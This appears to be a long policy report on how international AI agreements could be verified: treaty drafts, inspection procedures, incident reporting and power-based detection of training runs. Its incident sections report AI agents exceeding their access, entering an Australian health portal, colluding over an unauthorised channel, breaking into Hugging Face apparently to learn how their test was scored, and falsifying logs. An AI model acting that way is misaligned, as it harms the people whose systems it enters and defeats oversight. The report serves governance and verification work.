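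The American and Chinese militaries are working on a separate channel for crisis communication. A working group of defence officials from both countries first met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. The Pentagon gave no details of any agreement. The governments will have to decide which channel covers an incident that falls under both, such as a collision caused by a military drone's software.

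On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to some advanced chips. China objected, but the meeting went ahead. That is mildly encouraging, since Beijing has cut off military contacts during past disputes, but both governments also had a trade truce to protect. In May, Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, suggested that keeping chip exports out of the AI talks might improve the atmosphere, TAG24 reported. The governments have made that separation harder by placing the AI dialogue within the trade talks.

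In Shenzhen, Xi called on both countries to ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to the Xinhua account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day, Bessent announced a more specific understanding about the armed forces. VOA reported that no written statement from the talks included this understanding.

The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes two descriptions Bessent gave of the understanding. He first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first could cover a drone's choice of a single target, while the second might cover only the order to begin a campaign. Without a written text, neither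 government can show which of these it agreed to. By contrast, when Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 that humans would keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, both governments put it in writing.

Even with better wording, compliance would be hard to check, because the evidence would lie in military command software and in what officers did with its recommendations, which a state would be very reluctant to show a rival. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that, without clear limits, commanders could come to rely on a machine's advice under the pressure of war. An officer with ten seconds to approve a recommendation is still involved in the decision, so a state could satisfy either version of the understanding while its machines did nearly all the deciding.

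### A treaty with reports but no visits

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a binding treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain and the European Union signed on the first day. China took no part in the negotiations. Parties promise to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

Each party must report to a conference of the parties within two years of joining, and periodically after that, on what it has done to apply the treaty to public authorities and private companies. The parties also agree to exchange useful information, where appropriate, about AI that may significantly affect human rights, but they have no fixed duty to notify each other of an incident.

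Each party must have an independent domestic body to oversee compliance, but that body has no powers abroad. The treaty gives no party a right to visit another's laboratories or data centres. If parties disagree about how to apply the treaty, they must seek a settlement through negotiation or another peaceful method of their choice.

The treaty also exempts much of what an AI safety agreement would cover. It excludes national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also exempts most research on systems not yet available for use, so a large training run would usually fall outside it until the developer released the model. Other governments can compare a party's report with its published laws and court decisions, which is more than most readers of the biological convention's annual returns can do, but they would learn almost nothing about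 what its developers were training.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". It has four layers of control, according to Mondaq, a publisher of legal commentary. In the first, each company monitors its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment. An internal team checks whether those controls work and whether staff are fixing the problems they find. An external auditor or evaluator independently assesses the same controls, and an independent board committee oversees the reports from the internal team and the external assessor.

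The accord has no legal force, although Trump called it "morally binding". It sets no penalties and gives no federal agency the job of supervising the companies. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* compares it with agreements that the US government negotiates with companies to reduce the security risks of foreign investment. By law, those agreements must be effective, verifiable and enforceable. According to the article, the accord's signatories only "believe" that companies "should" adopt the four layers, and they use the firmer "will" only when promising to meet regularly to develop standards.

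The first layer covers the possibility that models might hack into systems in unintended ways, including the kind of break-in that happened that summer. But the audit reports go to the company's board, and the company need not publish them. The accord has no rules on who qualifies as an auditor or how independent of the company the auditor must be. American officials would need some other legal power to check the results, and Chinese officials could not check them at all.

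Domestic audits could still become useful to an international agreement. Nuclear inspection works partly this way, since each state keeps its own accounts of nuclear material and the IAEA tests them. An AI inspectorate could likewise start from auditors' records if the auditors followed a common standard and kept the evidence behind their conclusions. The accord's signatories accept that governments may eventually want to write its steps into law, which would be the time to add these requirements.

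### Outsiders inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit embedded evaluators, who come from outside organisations but work within the company, where they can follow a model's development as well as test the finished product. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for such evaluators in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, and his company committed to admitting them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match the commitment.

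An outside monitor invited into an AI company might learn about a training run that staff stopped because the model was misbehaving, which nobody could discover by testing the released version. The nearest precedent in arms control is the American monitors at Votkinsk, but a treaty gave them the right to be there, whereas a company can withdraw its invitation.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how far the two companies have carried out their pledges, because the companies have no legal duty to report on them. The information has to come from the companies or from the evaluators, who may need permission to speak. The companies could make the pledges easier to judge by publishing the evaluators' names, the systems they can examine and the rules on what they may disclose. Even then, a foreign government would be relying on people an American company chose.

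In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI also tested the safety of each other's released models, and they published the results in August. They used the ordinary customer interface, with some of the outer safeguards relaxed. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, and so made fewer false statements.

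A competitor's test is more convincing than a company's own because a competitor has both the skill and the motive to find faults. The models were already on sale, so each company could also check that it had received much the same product as everyone else. But neither company saw the other's training records or weights. The tests showed how particular models behaved and could not have shown whether either company was developing a more dangerous one.

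### The Australian portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government portal for health data. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. The government therefore did not know about the entry for 72 to 101 days, depending on when in June it happened. OpenAI had known for 10 to 40 of those days.

A reporting deadline would have shortened only the second delay. The first, longer delay arose because OpenAI failed to notice for at least a month what its agent had done. California, for example, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them. Under a similar limit, OpenAI's notice would have been on time if the company had learned of the entry on or after 26 August. California's law might not have required a report at all, since much of its definition of such incidents concerns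 death, injury or catastrophic risk, and any report would have gone to Californian officials.

The US-China channel would add another step. If the portal had been Chinese, OpenAI would have had to tell the US government, which would then have decided whether to tell Beijing. Triolo told VOA that both countries would first need domestic systems requiring major companies to report serious incidents. Without them, a government could truthfully say it knew of no incident because nobody had reported one to it.

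The notice was valuable mainly because it gave Australian officials somewhere to start looking. If they still had the portal's logs from June, they could probably establish which records the agent had opened. They would need OpenAI's records to establish why the agent had gone to the portal, what it had done with any data it copied and whether it had entered other systems. None of the arrangements described above gives Australia a right to those records.

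### Who examined the Hugging Face break-in?

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills at the time. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI established that its own agents had probably carried it out. Triolo's suggested trigger would have covered this break-in, but Chan's might not have.

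METR and Redwood Research, two American organisations that study AI risks, then investigated. In its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, METR reported that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to find out how the test was scored.

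If the victim had been a foreign government, it would have wanted this kind of evidence, because it bears on whether an attack was deliberate. The investigators got it because OpenAI let them examine its records of what the agents had done, written and reasoned. They had no legal right to the records, and OpenAI controlled the terms of access. The company had good reasons to cooperate, since the attack was already public and an outside account would be more believable than its own. It would have had much less reason to invite investigators in if the agents had broken into only its own systems.

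Investigators who depend on a company for evidence cannot easily tell whether they have all of it. In this case a partial check was possible, because Hugging Face had its own traces of the attack to compare with OpenAI's records. If a set of messages was missing from those records, Hugging Face's traces might show activity that the records did not explain. The comparison would not reveal an attack on another target if OpenAI had left it out.

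The developer's records could also have been wrong without its knowledge. VOA reported that the agents tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Arms inspectors have always had to consider that a host might doctor its files. At an AI laboratory, they would also have to consider whether the system under investigation could have altered the files. The safest evidence would come from recording equipment that the system could not reach.

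OpenAI, METR and Redwood published their reports on 26 August, 37 days after OpenAI linked the attack to its agents. That is fairly quick for an investigation of this size, but in a crisis between two nuclear powers it would be far too slow to settle whether an attack had been an accident, so the first warning would have to be credible on its own.

### A registry and containment standards

In October 2026, about 400 scientists signed a letter calling for an international body on AI, with standards for containment and a registry of incidents. Containment means keeping an AI system within the computers and networks its developer assigned to it, which OpenAI failed to do in both cases above.

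A registry could improve on a private channel between two governments if both victims and developers had to file reports. Hugging Face's entry would have appeared in July, and other members could have asked which developer's agents were responsible. A developer that stayed silent would have risked that its victim would expose it. The registry would work less well for an intrusion like the Australian one if the victim had noticed nothing.

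Governments have accepted a similar duty for nuclear accidents. Five months after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, they adopted a convention that requires a state to notify others at once of an accident whose radioactive release may cross a border and affect their safety. The convention does not provide for inspectors, but neighbouring countries can measure radiation themselves. Swedish instruments detected the fallout from Chernobyl before the Soviet Union admitted the accident. An AI registry would have no equivalent instrument, so it would depend much more on victims' logs and on people willing to report their employers.

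The two governments also disagree about whether such a body should exist. Beijing wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, a foreign ministry spokesman said in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", according to Stan. Both might accept a registry that only collected reports, because a state could join it without opening any buildings to inspectors.

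Containment standards would be harder to agree on, because they are worth little unless someone tests them. A government can judge from a foreign developer's description whether its design for separating agents from the internet is sound. But the government would need an inspector or on-site equipment that it trusted to find out whether the developer had built what it described.

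## Which inspection designs have been proposed for AI?

Researchers have designed several schemes for sending inspectors into foreign data centres to check on AI training. The schemes differ in who could order a visit, who could stop it, and how small a group of chips inspectors would have to watch.

### A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

The most detailed scheme is a complete draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task until researchers know how to control it, which could take decades. They accept that governments don't yet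 want such a treaty and call its numbers best guesses.

The United States and China would lead a coalition open to other states. They would be the first two members of its Executive Council, which would set policy. A Coalition Technical Body under a director-general would track chips and coordinate monitoring.

Under the draft, training runs below 10^22 FLOP would need no approval, runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need it, and larger ones would be illegal. A lower ceiling of 10^23 FLOP would apply to further training of models that existed before the treaty. These limits are strict enough that they would have barred the training of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. They chose a low ceiling because nobody can predict how large a run has to be before the model becomes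 dangerous.

Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be kept in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few private individuals. Scher and colleagues calculate that an undeclared cluster of 16 H100s, using low-precision arithmetic at half its rated speed, would take 7.3 days to reach the lower threshold of 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach the upper threshold of 10^24 FLOP.

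That margin would disappear if algorithms kept improving. The draft uses an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After three years, a model that once took 10^24 FLOP would take about 3.7 × 10^22, which the same 16 chips could supply in 27 days. The draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient training and better AI chips. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers and place auditors in organisations whose work was close to the banned research.

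Governments would have 120 days to find all their larger clusters, move them into declared facilities and give the technical body a register of the chips. They would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Inspectors could watch the initial move into declared facilities, so they would be on site from the first months of the treaty.

Suppose a Brazilian company wanted to train a translation model with 10^23 FLOP. Brazil would have to report the plan in advance and give the technical body's staff supervised access to the code and data. Inspectors would check that the company used only methods on an approved list. An American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, would each have to approve the run in writing. The technical body could later ask for copies of the partly trained model and pause the run if the model's behaviour was worrying.

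Declared sites would be monitored continuously. Methods could include inspectors, cameras and measurements of electricity use. If the technical body could not tell whether a site's chips were doing forbidden work, the operator would have to switch them off. This rule is expensive for the operator, but it makes verification easier because inspectors can confirm that a chip is idle much more easily than they can establish what it is computing.

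### Can a council member veto its own inspection?

Any party with credible information could request a challenge inspection of a suspected site, and the technical body's own analysis could also lead to one. Once the Executive Council called for the inspection, the host would have 24 hours to grant access. In the meantime, officials could watch the site and search the people and vehicles leaving it. The host and the accuser would both have to approve the inspectors, and no country would have to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year.

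The procedure is weakest before the 24 hours begin, because Article X requires the council to approve a challenge inspection by consensus. The council starts with two members, the United States and China. As drafted, either could veto an inspection on its own territory, since the articles on the council, inspections and disputes do not require a member to stand aside in such cases.

MIRI modelled its inspection procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention but reversed the voting rule. Under the convention, the accused state has no vote, and an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote to stop it. Even the nuclear test-ban treaty, which requires votes in favour, does not let a single state block an inspection.

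The clause would work better against countries other than the United States and China. These two could agree to inspect a site in a third state, which would have no seat on the council unless they had given it one. The challenge procedure would therefore help the two leading AI powers police everyone else but do little to settle their suspicions of each other, even though they are the states most capable of a secret training run on a dangerous scale.

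Barring the accused from voting would create a different problem, because in a council of two the accuser would then decide alone. The chemical convention's rule would have the same result, because the accuser would never vote to stop its own request. A two-member council would therefore give either the accused a veto or the accuser the power to inspect at will. That power may be acceptable if a quota limits it, since the United States and Russia inspected each other on that basis for years. But a government that wanted a neutral judgement would need other states on the council, or a director-general with the power to order visits.

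Enlarging the council would not help while it decides by consensus, because each new member could block inspections of itself and its allies. If five members each independently approved 90% of requests, the council would approve 59%.

The veto is reasonably defensible, because Washington and Beijing may both be unwilling to sign a treaty without one, and Scher and colleagues think no agreement can work unless both belong to it. The two governments could also trade visits, each admitting a team in return for access to a site on the other side. Besides challenge inspections, the draft relies on both countries' intelligence services, protection for whistleblowers, and inspectors at declared sites, and a veto would not affect what inspectors had already seen.

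The draft gives an accuser some leverage too. American inspectors could withhold approval from any Chinese training run above 10^22 FLOP, so if China blocked an inspection, the United States could refuse to approve any such runs until the inspection team was admitted. Neither a training run nor an inspection can go ahead while the two sides disagree about it. Negotiators could strengthen the procedure by adding a rule that a country which blocks an inspection automatically loses its permission to train.

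### From a blocked visit to a military strike

A veto would still give the accuser some evidence of a violation, though far from proof. Suppose again that a government is 70% confident that its rival is complying. If a violator would always block the visit, and a compliant state would block it half the time for fear of spies, a veto would lower that confidence to 54%.

Under the draft, a party can raise a concern directly with another, which must acknowledge it within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. If that fails, the council can order more monitoring, require the violator to give up hardware or call for sanctions. But these decisions presumably need consensus as well, so the accused party could block them. Article XII also lets a single state take "protective actions" if it has credible evidence of a dangerous violation. These include cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips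 and military attacks on data centres.

The draft treats force as a last resort. Except in emergencies, a state should first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China both have vetoes. The draft would require the council's approval for an inspection visit but not for an attack. An accusing state that could not get inspectors into a building might therefore have to choose between tolerating its doubts and using force. An inspection would be most useful at this stage because it could show that the suspicion was wrong.

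Time would also be short. Under the draft's own assumptions, a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s could complete a forbidden run of 10^24 FLOP in about 12 days. If the accuser waited five days for clarification and another for access, half of that time would pass, not counting the council's deliberations, for which the article on inspections sets no deadline. With 10,000 chips, the run would take about 28 hours.

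The quota of 20 visits is well above the seven that the United States wanted in the 1963 nuclear test-ban talks, and close to the 18 a year allowed under New START. But New START inspectors visited listed bases, while challenge inspectors would be looking for something hidden. If intelligence agencies had narrowed the search to 100 buildings, 20 random visits would have a one in five chance of finding the right one. Any such quota would be a political judgement, as Daley observes of the test-ban numbers.

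The draft also handles secrets inconsistently. Challenge inspectors must pass to the council only information relevant to the treaty, but the technical body must give the United States and China everything it receives or generates, unfiltered. Both governments would therefore get anything an inspector reported. A third country's main protection would be the discretion of the inspectors on site, many of whom might be American or Chinese.

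### Who inspects whom?

Past treaties offer some evidence on whether states should inspect each other or leave inspections to an international body. The Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University keeps a database of arms control agreements, which researchers used at a two-day event in April 2026. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, examines 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015.

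In two-party treaties, the parties inspected each other in 95% of cases and an institution supplied the inspectors in 4.9%. In treaties with many parties, institutions supplied the inspectors in 47.4% of cases. These percentages are consistent with institutional inspection in 3 of 61 mechanisms in two-party treaties and 18 of 38 in the others. Andersson Sundén and colleagues say the difference arises because mutual visits are difficult to organise among many states and because findings from a neutral secretariat are more credible.

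This is moderate precedent for an international AI inspectorate, although they call it strong. Slightly more than half of the mechanisms in many-party treaties had no institutional inspectors. The mechanisms are also not independent cases, because one treaty can contain several. The figures count the mechanisms negotiators chose and don't measure whether those mechanisms caught violators.

MIRI's draft is unusual because it would be a worldwide treaty in which officials from two of the parties would approve training runs in all the others. An Indian government that distrusted both Washington and Beijing might accept international civil servants in its data centres much more readily than American and Chinese officials. But Washington and Beijing might not trust the civil servants to be competent or impartial. The treaty could instead place an international team at every site and also let the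 United States and China send their own officials to each other's sites.

The Uppsala data also cover national technical means, such as satellites. All ten clauses that forbid interference with them, and all seven that forbid deliberate concealment, come from bilateral treaties. Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude that protecting such methods in a multilateral AI treaty would be new. This seems overstated, because Scher and colleagues point to similar language in the 1996 test-ban treaty, which is open to every state. Their own draft includes both kinds of clause.

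### Alarms in place of accusations

The Uppsala proposal would create a new international organisation with three layers of verification. The first is a permanent monitoring network that collects data on electricity grids, chip exports and cloud computing use, as well as information that operators volunteer. The second is visits, which could be routine at the largest sites or follow an anomaly or a member's request. The third is a right to demand a challenge inspection, with automatic triggers. If the data on computing crossed a preset threshold, an inspection would follow without any state having to make an accusation.

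Andersson Sundén and colleagues designed the third layer in response to the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which no state has used its right to request a challenge inspection. An automatic trigger would spare governments the diplomatic consequences of accusing a state that a great power protects. It would also make inspections less insulting, because the same rule would apply to every state and most would probably trigger an inspection eventually.

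However, people would soon stop taking the alarms seriously if too many were false. If the network checked 1,000 data centres every week, and each check had a one in 1,000 chance of raising a false alarm, it would produce about 52 false alarms a year. If it also caught two real violations, only about 4% of its alarms would be genuine. MIRI's draft limits challenge inspections in any one country to 20 a year. To keep false alarms down to that number, no more than one in every 2,600 checks could raise one. Engineers would have to learn what a normal data centre looks like before anyone could set the trigger sensibly.

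Setting the trigger would also be political. A government that could not block an inspection might push for a threshold too high to be reached, or dispute the sensor readings afterwards. And the suspected state controls much of the data that the trigger depends on. A country hiding a data centre would be unlikely to volunteer its records, and could falsify its electricity figures. Automatic triggers therefore suit declared sites, which would have instruments installed, better than the secret sites that challenge inspections are designed for.

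An automatic trigger would allow inspections to begin even when states are reluctant to accuse each other, but the host state could still refuse to admit inspectors. North Korea refused the IAEA's special inspection in 1993, although no rival state had to accuse it formally.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues acknowledge that their analogy with chemical inspections is limited, because AI inspectors might have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, not just whether a substance is present. They also expect that inspectors will have to revise their procedures continually because AI changes quickly. MIRI's draft would partly address this by letting its director-general change a threshold immediately in an emergency, though the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

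Pay is another difficulty. According to the Uppsala proposal, inspectors at the IAEA and the OPCW earn between $80,000 and $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on the most advanced AI may earn between $500,000 and $3 million. Paying 100 inspectors, roughly the number the OPCW has, $500,000 each would cost $50 million a year. That is a modest sum for a treaty between major powers, equal to the cost of about 1,600 H100s at MIRI's price. Independence would be a harder problem, since the inspectors' most likely next employers would be the companies they inspect.

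### An agency that sends inspectors last

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a slower route through an International AI Agency. The agency would encourage the development and sharing of AI and set safeguards for it, much as the IAEA both promotes nuclear power and conducts inspections.

The agency would grow in five phases. In the first, national AI safety institutes, which test models for their governments, would evaluate the newest systems. In the second, they would share results and methods through their international network. In the third, governments would turn common practice into agreed safeguards at a series of summits. In the fourth, the agency would compare what companies published with what the rules required, and try out remote monitoring. Auditors would visit data centres only in the fifth phase, to check that nobody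 had tampered with the chips' monitoring features.

The IAEA set a precedent for starting small when its first safeguards, in the late 1950s and early 1960s, covered only research reactors and small power reactors. But the early phases of Belfield's plan depend on domestic rules, and the 2023 executive order on which he based the American part no longer applies. That order included a duty to notify the government of large training runs.

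Belfield and MIRI also start with different countries. Belfield's proposed agency would grow out of cooperation among the United States and its allies. When he wrote, China took part in the summits but was outside the network of safety institutes. MIRI starts with the United States and China because a halt that left out either would fail. An agency of allies would be far easier to create, but its first inspections would be in the countries its members distrust least.

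Belfield works with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times MIRI's ceiling, and expects international rules to focus on five to ten of the largest companies. His inspectorate could therefore be much smaller than MIRI's, which would have to account for every cluster worth more than about half a million dollars. But his scheme would fail sooner if better algorithms let developers do dangerous work below the threshold. He says it would be much less compelling if algorithms improved greatly or developers learned to spread training across many sites.

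Belfield would enforce the rules by controlling access to chips. Under a separate agreement, a state could import the most advanced chips only if the agency had certified its domestic regulation. He notes that many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, while each item controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group has 6 to 59 manufacturers. This would give the agreement real power over countries that have to import their chips. It would have little power over the United States, whose companies design most of these chips, and less over China than it would once have had, because China is building its own supply chain.

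Designers also have to decide whether to inspect governments or individual facilities. Belfield compares his agency with an earlier proposal by Trager and others for an international organisation that would certify jurisdictions, as a UN agency does for civil aviation. This organisation would examine a country's regulators and leave them to examine the companies. This requires fewer inspectors and exposes fewer trade secrets. But it is a poor way to catch a government running its own secret project, because that government would be unlikely to send its regulators to the site.

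### Which agreements could anyone verify?

Harack and colleagues work from the other end, taking six examples of agreements and asking which ones states could verify.

| Agreement | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
| Share AI chips | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
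| Pool resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to emergencies in computing | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computation in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The 2026 arrangements between Washington and Beijing fall at both ends of this table. An exchange of good practice on testing belongs in the first row. The understanding that humans should be involved in military decisions is closest to the last row, where even five years of work would bring only limited improvement.

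MIRI's thresholds belong in the fifth row, yet Scher and colleagues think their treaty could work if governments adopted it now. Harack and colleagues make different assumptions about what inspectors must tolerate, and deliberately plan for the worst case. They assume that developers can split a training run across many small data centres at little cost, that algorithms improve rapidly, and that armies and intelligence services use the same kinds of chips for secret work that a treaty might have to cover. They would protect those secrets with special verification hardware and a jointly verified data centre, neither of which exists at the necessary scale. In place of this equipment, MIRI would use resident inspectors and the power to switch chips off.

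MIRI's approach would be quicker to introduce but harder to accept. MIRI partly concedes this in its draft, which allows less physical access for foreign inspectors at sites that matter to national security and uses more automated checks instead. Those are the sites where inspectors would most need the equipment that engineers have yet to finish, so the draft's claim to be workable now is strongest for ordinary commercial data centres.

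*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten methods by whose cooperation they need. A state can use five without the suspect's consent: remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Three require access: inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers. The last two, chips that report their location and chips that report forbidden use, require chip makers' cooperation.

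These categories overlap. Wasil and colleagues think that to detect an illegal training run, inspectors at a data centre would probably need its chips to log their own activity. Inspectors might therefore have very little evidence to examine under a treaty that granted generous access but had no provisions on hardware.

The two teams recommend different incentives for whistleblowers. MIRI's draft offers asylum and protection from retaliation, but leaves out payment because governments might see it as bribing their citizens to defect. Wasil and colleagues would consider rewards. They cite an American programme for reporting financial fraud, under which three people shared $83 million, a fifth of the settlement in their case. They also suggest regular interviews with staff, since a determined violator might prevent employees from contacting a foreign authority. Employees would also need less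 courage to report a problem in an interview held every few months than to seek out an inspector themselves.

### How much would inspectors have to prove?

In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that mutual restraint on the most advanced AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they argue that limits on how such AI is developed and deployed can be open to verification, reporting and independent audit.

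Suppose each government values shared restraint at 4, racing alone at 3, a race between both sides at 2, and being the only one to hold back at 0. If p is a government's confidence that its rival is holding back, the expected value of restraint is 4p and that of racing is 3p + 2(1 − p), so restraint is the better choice when p is above two-thirds. Inspectors would only have to raise each side's confidence above that level and keep it there.

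If racing alone were worth 5, more than shared restraint, the government would face the prisoner's dilemma that Harack and colleagues describe. Unless racing carried a penalty, the government would race however confident it was that its rival would hold back. The game the two countries face depends on whether their leaders fear losing control of AI more than they hope to win a lasting lead. That question matters at least as much as the number of inspection visits, and even a good inspectorate can't settle it.

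### How do the procedures compare?

The table sets the inspection proposals beside the chemical convention.

| Design | Arms-control model | Who may request a visit | Who may block it | Notice | Who inspects | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Chemical convention, for challenges | Any party, or the council after the technical body's analysis | Any council member, at first the United States or China | Access within 24 hours of the council's call | A team that host and accuser both approve | More monitoring, loss of hardware or sanctions; single states may use force |
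| Andersson Sundén and colleagues | OPCW for the institution, test-ban treaty for the monitoring network | Member states, or an automatic trigger | No blocking vote proposed | Not set | A new international inspectorate | Not set |
| Belfield | IAEA, with a chip agreement like the Non-Proliferation Treaty | The agency, through its audits | A state that does not admit auditors | For pilot projects to work out | Agency auditors | No imports of advanced chips without certification |
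| Wasil and colleagues | Several, including nuclear monitoring and export checks | Left to later work | Left to later work | Left to later work | National or international inspectors | Left to later work |
| Chemical convention | – | Any member state | 31 of 41 council members, within 12 hours | At least 12 hours before arrival, then up to 108 hours before entry | OPCW inspectors | The council decides, by two-thirds of all members |

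MIRI's draft is the only AI proposal here with a full procedure, which is partly why its faults are easy to find. The Uppsala proposal removes the need for an accuser but does not explain what would happen if a host refused entry or inspectors found a violation. A useful next draft could combine the two, with MIRI's deadlines and quota, an international team, and a trigger or neutral council that the accused could not block alone.

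Even then, the 24-hour deadline would be more effective against moving hardware than against deleting or copying data. A thousand H100s fill about 125 servers, so observers at the gate would have a fair chance of noticing if the host tried to remove them before the team entered. But searching every car at the exit would not stop a technician from deleting files or sending a copy of the finished model to another site.

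## What could inspectors establish inside a declared data centre?

Inspectors in a declared data centre can count the machines, but they can't see what the machines are computing. Engineers have therefore proposed instruments and procedures that would let inspectors draw conclusions about the computation, ideally without learning the operator's secrets.

Scher and Thiergart set three goals for verification: to establish where the AI chips are, that they are not carrying out a large training run, and that tests of a finished model are genuine. Inspectors could follow roughly this order as they moved through the site. Suppose the operator has declared 20,000 chips in 2,500 servers and says that all the chips are serving customers.

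### Counting the chips

Inspectors would start with the operator's list of equipment. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, models this list on the inventory that nuclear facilities send to the IAEA, which gives the type, form, quantity and exact location of all their material. A data centre would list its chips, other processors, memory, storage, networking equipment and cooling systems. Krawec rates the idea's feasibility as low for now, because no international body has the power to demand such a list.

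The other equipment on the list would help inspectors judge whether the number of chips is plausible. An H100 draws up to about 700 watts, so 20,000 of them at full load need about 14 megawatts, in addition to the power for the rest of the site. If the operator had installed cooling and power for three times as many chips, the inspectors would want to know why. They could also open randomly chosen servers and compare the chips with the list. If 5% of the servers had missing or substituted chips, checking 59 servers would give a 95% chance of finding at least one of them.

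A serial number is weak proof of a chip's identity, since someone could copy it onto another chip. A secret digital key inside the chip would be better, because only that chip could use the key to sign an answer to a random question. Scher and Thiergart describe how servers around the world could also locate the chip by sending it questions and timing its signed answers. Signals travel about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within one millisecond can be at most 100 kilometres away. The operator would reveal only the chip's approximate location. But anyone who extracted the key could answer from somewhere else. Today's chips need better protection against that, whereas inspectors could start counting chips by hand immediately.

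A rival could learn from an inventory how much computing power the operator has, and from a series of inventories how fast the operator is expanding. An intelligence agency would object to disclosing this, though a company that announces its data centres in press releases may not mind much.

### Keeping them in place

A chip count is out of date once any chip is moved, so inspectors could seal the servers and leave cameras at the doors and loading bays. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from MIRI, doubts that seals alone could stop a highly capable state in the near future. Cankaya would add a continuous record of who enters and which machines they touch, and perhaps guards from varied backgrounds. Sensors would detect radio or sound signals that might carry data out of the building, and would send inspectors only an alarm.

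The operator would have reason to distrust the inspectors' equipment too. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip in a way that is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. According to Cankaya, nuclear arms control researchers tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, but failed with anything beyond extremely simple chips. In Cankaya's design, the only parts both sides would have to trust are optical ones without electronics, such as fibres that split a beam of light, and both sides could examine these parts under a microscope. For everything else, each side would use its own computers and compare the results.

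### What can a power meter show?

During a large training run, thousands of chips compute together, pause to exchange results and start again about once a second, so their power use rises and falls in step. Chips that serve customers have no steady rhythm because requests arrive at irregular times. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, used simulated data to test whether a meter on a site's electricity supply could detect the training rhythm, even when it drifted.

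Two other experiments measured a real chip at close range. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200 and used examples of AI training to teach their software to recognise it. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, also probed an H200 but taught the software only what permitted work looks like, so that it would flag anything different. Inspectors using this second method don't need to anticipate every way of disguising prohibited work, but they need temporary access to the operator's chips to record the permitted work.

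| | Gargiulo and Kulp | Kimpson | Kimpson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Position of the meter** | Cables of one chip | Cables of one chip | Power supply of a whole site |
| **Data** | 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work, plus 680 of disguised training | 23.4 hours, with one small model | Simulated, in five-minute readings |
| **Undisguised training** | 97% accuracy in telling training, serving and other work apart | Flagged at least 99.9% of five-second windows | Detected at least 96% of runs |
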